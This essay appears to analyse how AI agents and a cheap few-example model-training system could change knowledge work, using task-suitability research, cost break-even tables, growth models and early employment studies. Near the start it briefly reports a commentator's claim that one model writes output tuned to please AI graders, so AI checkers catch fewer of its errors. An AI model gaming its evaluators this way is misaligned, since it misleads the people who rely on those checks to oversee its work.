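In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling the same model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. The request was very loose, so Fable had to decide a fair amount of what to do next itself. The plan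 can be judged in an afternoon, but it will take months to find out whether the salespeople subscribe and whether the agent changes course if they don't. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI at intellectual work on a computer, a definition he says leaves out most actual jobs.

The best score Hindustan Times reports on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is 53.9%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. A model can also fail by misunderstanding the request. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. In a coordinated team, that trait lowers the share of errors that an AI checker catches.

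So current agents coordinate well when the product is familiar and its parts are testable, and much less well when success depends on what somebody had in mind. If they get better at the second kind of work too, combining them with a system that trains models would automate knowledge work in general, but it would be hard to credit the training for this. Neither the account of the operating system nor Mollick's mentions the agent training a new model for any part of the job. The subagents apparently did the work with the general abilities they already had. A coordinator might have a model trained for a part that recurs thousands of times or needs more depth than a prompt can give.

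The model-training system would be responsible for automating the whole job only if it could also train the coordinator, since "run this project" is itself a task. The examples would have to be whole projects, including the plans people abandoned and why. Few offices have records of even five comparable projects. WorkFactory dealt with a similar shortage by having a strong general model do the work and training a smaller model to copy it, so the breadth came from a model that was already general.

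Without a coordinator, the user has to coordinate the models. The biologist would request models for counting, statistics and drafting, and would have to look over their results herself to notice the untreated mice. An agent that read all the results every evening might notice them for her. It wouldn't need a new model, but it would have to know what the experiment was for and recognize that a slow rise in the numbers was odd enough to mention, even though the numbers were correct.

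## What would happen to knowledge workers

For most of the computer age, a program could do a task only if somebody could write down the steps. Economists used this fact to explain which jobs computers took over. A payroll clerk followed rules that a programmer could copy, so firms came to need fewer clerks. A manager choosing between two candidates for promotion could not have written down how she decided, so software did not take over that decision.

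In 2014 David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this problem Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had observed that people know more than they can tell. A birdwatcher, for example, can identify a species from half a second of movement and be unable to say how. Autor described two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a machine needs no judgement, as a warehouse does when it lays out its aisles for robots. Or they can use machine learning, in which the machine works out the rule from examples. At the time, he found its results erratic.

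The birdwatcher would give the model-training system twenty clips labeled by species and wouldn't have to explain how she identified them. But someone who can't state a rule would also struggle to judge whether twenty examples cover it. She may not realize that she also relies on the time of year until the model reports a summer visitor in January.

### Which jobs would look more exposed

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight features that make a task suitable for machine learning. Several of them would matter less if a few examples were enough to train a model.

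| Feature that makes a task suitable | With the model-training system |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Matters a little less, since examples can show what is hard to define |
| Large digital data sets | No longer needed for training, still useful for testing |
| Clear feedback and goals | Still needed |
| No long chains of reasoning | Language models have already made this matter less |
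| No need to explain decisions | Unchanged |
| Tolerance for error | Unchanged |
| A task that changes slowly | Matters less, since retraining takes only a few new examples |
| No physical skill | Unchanged |

A year later, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, expanded the checklist to 23 statements. They paid online workers to rate 2,069 work activities from the US government's catalogue of occupations on each statement, from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.47. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and economists were almost exactly in the middle.

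Nobody has repeated the exercise on the assumption that a few examples are enough, but the change is easy to estimate. If three of the 23 statements concern the amount of data and the stability of the task, and an average task's rating on each rises from 2 to 5, its score would rise by 9/23, or about 0.39, to 3.86. That is well above the scores of three-quarters of the tasks in the original study.

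The system would do little to make credit authorisers' work (3.78) easier to automate, because lenders already have millions of old decisions on file. It would make the most difference to jobs with few records. Archaeologists scored 3.11, and although much of their work is physical, some of it is sorting pottery fragments from one site into types that no public collection covers. The system would bring such specialists closer to clerks in how easily their work can be automated.

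Because the scores are averages, a good rating on one statement can make up for a bad rating on another. A task rated 5 on 22 statements and 1 on feedback would score 4.83, higher than anything in the study, yet a system with no way to tell good attempts from bad might be unable to learn it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations had at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, and that few, if any, had only suitable ones. Suitability scores also varied far more between tasks within a job than between jobs. They therefore expected firms to redesign jobs more often than abolish them, with workers giving up the suitable tasks and doing more of the others. They did not consider the cost of automating each task, which the model-training system would change most.

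### When a rare task becomes worth training for

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out which visual tasks American firms could automate for less than they pay people to do them. As The Decoder reported, 36% of jobs outside farming had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one worth automating. The cost of fitting a system to one firm's task was a large part of the reason. In one of the paper's examples, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A perfect system would save the bakery $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to build and maintain.

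Now take an invented office task. Training a model for it costs $35 in computing and two hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour, which makes $155. Each use then saves $4 of somebody's time, after paying for the check. The model pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{155}{4}\approx 39$$

uses. If the firm had to commission a custom project for $20,000 instead, it would need 5,000 uses.

| How often the task comes up | $155 model pays off after | $20,000 project pays off after |
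|---|---|---|
| 2,000 times a year | a week | two and a half years |
| Every working day | eight weeks | 20 years |
| Every week | nine months | 100 years |
| Every month | just over three years | more than 400 years |

Daily and weekly tasks that were impractical to automate, such as reformatting one supplier's price list or answering letters about an unusual type of insurance claim, would become worth automating. A task that comes up once a year would still take 39 years to provide enough examples.

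How much more work such a system could automate depends on how the work is spread over tasks. Suppose a firm does its most common task 50,000 times, its second most common half as often, its third a third as often, and so on. If a model is worth training only for tasks done at least 5,000 times, ten tasks qualify. If the threshold falls to 39, 1,282 tasks qualify. The number of models rises 128-fold, but the work they do rises only about 2.6-fold, because each new model does so little. The firm's payroll could therefore shrink much less than the number of models suggests.

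*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds fixed costs, like that of training a model, into a general theory of automation. Whether AI or a person is cheaper then depends on how often a task is done, which favours large firms. Cheap training would weaken that advantage, so small firms, which rarely do anything 5,000 times, might gain the most. According to a Brookings article on the computer-vision research, firms will first automate the tasks where it already pays, and the rest will have to wait for much lower costs or new business models, such as one supplier serving a thousand bakeries.

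The model-training system would lower the cost of automation. TIME pointed out that language models had already begun to do so when the computer-vision research came out, because people could adapt them with few labelled examples. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told the magazine it was plausible that this would increase adoption.

### Why checking becomes the main expense

The $4 saving in the example is what remains after checking the model's answer, as it would be if the task took ten minutes by hand, at a cost of $10, and the check cost $6. Over 1,000 uses, the firm would spend $155 on the model and $6,000 on checking. Free training would cut the total by 2.5%, while halving the checking time would cut it by almost half. If the check cost $9, the firm would save only $1 per use, and the model would need 155 uses to pay for itself.

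The $155 estimate is also optimistic. At ten minutes each, a worker can produce only twelve examples in two hours. By the rule of three, the firm needs 60 more worked cases to show that the model is right at least 95% of the time, and those take ten hours and cost $600. That brings the total to $755, which the firm recovers after 189 uses, or nearly four years for a weekly task. A firm that already has sixty good cases on file saves the $600, but such firms tend to do the task often.

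The expert's time soon costs more than the computing. If checking stays expensive, much of the saved labour will go into checking by people who know the task well enough to spot a mistake.

### Adding up the tasks

Economists have three main ways of getting from single tasks to the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, multiplies. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become cheaper, the gain in productivity is the share of the economy that those tasks make up, times the average saving on them. His figures give

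$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066$$

or 0.66% over ten years. About a fifth of work is exposed to AI, 23% of that is worth automating within the decade (a figure he took from the computer-vision research), and the average saving is 14.4% of the cost of a task.

The model-training system would affect the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which is 23%. If every exposed task became worth automating, the gain would be 2.9%, or under 0.3% a year. A much larger gain would require a larger saving on each task. If machines did the exposed tasks without any labour, which makes up a little over half the cost, the gain would be about 10%.

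This method works best for small changes, and it leaves out anything AI might do to speed up science or create new kinds of work. Its results are also sensitive to the numbers used. Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

The bottleneck models are built for large changes. If software takes over 80% of a worker's hours and does that part instantly, the worker can spend all her time on the remaining 20%, and so can produce at most

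$$\frac{1}{1-0.8}=5$$

times as much. If the software takes over 99%, the limit is 100 times. The last few tasks matter enormously, and a system that handles nearly everything may still leave a firm waiting for one person.

The limit of five assumes that each finished job needs as much of the remaining work as before. Often some exchange is possible, for instance when an adviser sends clients a longer analysis and holds a shorter meeting. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe total output as

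$$Y=\Big(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\Big)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They set $\sigma$ below 1, which makes every task essential. Even infinite amounts of all the other tasks can't lift output above that of the scarcest one. With $\sigma$ close to zero, the worker's limit is five. With $\sigma$ at one half, it comes to 25, because she does five times as much of the scarce work and the abundance of everything else makes up for part of the shortage. Few people could say which value fits a law firm.

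Whether such workers keep their jobs depends on how much more of their work customers buy when its price falls. Suppose a group of accountants becomes five times as productive and competition cuts the price of their work to a fifth. If customers then buy a little over twice as much, the accountants' hours fall by 55%. If they buy eleven times as much, hours more than double. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell mention air travel, where prices fell and employment grew because people flew so much more. It's hard to imagine people wanting eleven times as many tax returns, though they might want far more legal advice than they can now afford.

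Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic". A system designed to automate new tasks would therefore work on what contributed most to past productivity growth.

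But a firm that switches to a machine as soon as the machine is as cheap as a worker gains nothing that day, as with the 39th use in the example. The firm gains later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves slowly. Cheaper training would save money immediately only for tasks far above the break-even point.

Their forecasts for the coming decades differ widely. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, which means the model has stopped being useful by then. In both cases growth speeds up for at least fifty years or until income becomes infinite, which happens only after machines have taken over the last essential tasks. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which hypothesis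 to test, however fast a computer does the calculations.

### When nothing essential is left

In the third group of models, machines can do all valuable work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are necessary for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. He concludes that as computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages move towards the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes computing that rents for $3, the bookkeeper's wage moves towards $3 an hour. A profession whose work takes a thousand times as much computing would earn far more.

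Labour's share of national income also falls to zero in this model, though pay need not fall. If total pay stayed at $10 trillion while the economy grew from $20 trillion to $1,000 trillion, labour's share would drop from half to 1%. The owners of the computers would receive the rest, and output would hardly change if everybody stopped working.

Fortune (2026) reports another of Restrepo's conclusions, that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough to justify the computing. This is almost the opposite of the result for cheap training, where a $155 model becomes worthwhile for a weekly task. Both can be true if computing becomes extremely valuable elsewhere. A firm wouldn't spend $35 of computing on sorting grant applications if a drug company would pay $500 for the same hours of computing.

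In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model tasks by how much computing they need. If there is a limit to how much computing human tasks need, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse, possibly before the last task is automated. Wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough harder tasks left for people.

These accounts disagree about whether people will keep any tasks that the rest of the economy can't do without. Acemoglu assumes AI will reach only a modest part of work within ten years. Jones and Tonetti expect some essential tasks to stay with people for a long time, while Restrepo assumes that eventually none will. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to these bottleneck tasks.

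The model-training system, as defined, still relies on a person to supply the examples and judge the result. If that work can't be done without people, it is an essential task, and the bottleneck models apply. Restrepo's model applies only if machines also decide what to ask for and whether the answer is good.

### Who gains

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe a "learning apprentice", a program that helps a worker and uses each of the worker's decisions as a training example. Since it learns from everyone it helps, it may become better than any one of them. It can reliably surpass the whole team only where it can learn from independent evidence of the right answer, such as biopsies that show which skin lesions were cancer.

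In the invented example, the expert earned $120 for spending two hours preparing examples. If the task comes up 2,000 times a year, the firm saves $8,000 annually and needs little more from her. She might reasonably ask for a share of the savings, but she has little bargaining power because the system needs only a dozen examples. The firm can get those from any competent colleague or from old files, which normally belong to the employer.

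Something similar has already happened on a small scale in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 support staff using software that had learned from past conversations to suggest replies. With it, staff resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled staff improved by 34%, while the most skilled and experienced hardly improved. The software seems to have passed on the habits of the best staff, whose conversations had supplied its most useful examples.

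A firm using the model-training system would presumably get examples from its best people, since the model copies whoever teaches it. Patel argues that the very best knowledge workers add a disproportionate share of the value, because one weak component can spoil a whole piece of work. If so, a few outstanding experts could be worth a lot as teachers, provided examples can capture their skill and they negotiate before handing the examples over.

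Owners of large data sets would probably lose some of their advantage. A bank with ten million labelled transactions has a big lead over a small lender when training a model takes that many, but only a small lead when it takes twenty. Their data would still be valuable for testing, where 300 clean cases give a more reliable result than 12, and for tasks whose rare exceptions appear only in a large collection. Whoever owns the system would gain the most, unless several companies offer similar ones and competition drives the price down to the cost of computing.

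The work that remains may also be worse for workers. Machine learning suits tasks whose results are easy to measure, so people would be left with tasks whose results are hard to measure, such as deciding whom to hire or whether to open a branch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this shifts risk from the firm to its workers. A bookkeeper can prove that she coded 800 bills correctly, but someone paid for good judgement about branches may have a bad year because of bad luck, which her employer can't easily tell from bad judgement.

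Beginners could lose the work that teaches them their trade, because its simple, frequent, easily checked tasks are the first that anybody would train a model for. The results for support staff suggest that AI can teach novices as well as replace them, but this depends on how they use it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

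Experienced people can lose skills too. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* reported that after Polish clinics introduced software that points out growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't randomised, and the doctors were busier in the later period, so the software may not explain the whole drop.

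The loss of junior work would affect the system as well as the workers. The system relies on people who can choose good examples and recognise bad results, and people learn this by doing the task. A firm that automates its junior accountants' work this year saves money at once, but in ten years it may have nobody who can check the models. No single firm has much reason to keep training juniors, because competitors can hire the accountants it trains.

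### Whether firms would adopt it slowly

Firms may take years to adopt a tool that pays for itself in weeks. Patel doesn't accept slow adoption as an excuse for weak AI sales, and expects a truly capable AI to be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all the company's messages and files in minutes and pick up the skills of the firm's other AI workers. Hiring a person is also risky because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, while a firm would already know how well another copy of a tested model works.

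Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the other side in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI itself. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask how trials could become faster, and they criticise those who would simply protect existing professions, for example by banning legal advice from AI.

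*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Electricity is a good precedent for slow change. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor without moving anything else. The big gains came around the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. An office that adds a trained model to each existing job is like a factory that has only replaced its steam engine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise expect that firms will have to break jobs into tasks and recombine them.

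Patel's argument applies better to an AI that resembles a person on a server than to the model-training system, because a model trained to detect macrophages, for example, can't read the company's messages or find out who signs the invoices.

Programmers took up AI very quickly, which shows that firms don't always adopt slowly when a tool works. But programmers also choose and build their own tools, and their work comes with tests, so they had less to reorganise than a hospital would. One-person businesses would be a better test of whether slow adoption is due to how firms are organised or to the models themselves, because a freelance translator or bookkeeper needs nobody's permission and has no departments to rearrange. If they took up trained models as slowly as large firms, the models would be the more likely cause.

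### Jobs and pay so far

Epoch AI noted that AI's effect on the overall economy was still muted in early 2026. Studies of particular groups of workers have found more mixed effects, with young people faring worst.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records for millions of American workers up to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed work after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Pay changed little, so firms seem to have adjusted by employing fewer young people.

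Using the career histories of workers at about 285,000 American firms, Lichtinger and Hosseini's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) also found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not. This was mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

The timing leaves room for doubt about AI's role, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would also have hurt young programmers. The payroll study allows for this by comparing workers inside the same firm in the same month, but a firm in trouble may stop hiring young programmers before it stops hiring young nurses. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from those that don't in ways that no data set fully records.

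In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect of chatbots larger than 1% on pay or hours. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time.

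The two findings can both be right. The Danish study mainly measures people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop recruiting without changing their pay or hours. A 3% time saving is also about what one would expect from a general chatbot that helps occasionally and hasn't been trained on the firm's own tasks. A system that could learn those tasks from a few examples would save more time on each, and the American figures suggest that applicants for junior posts would be affected first.
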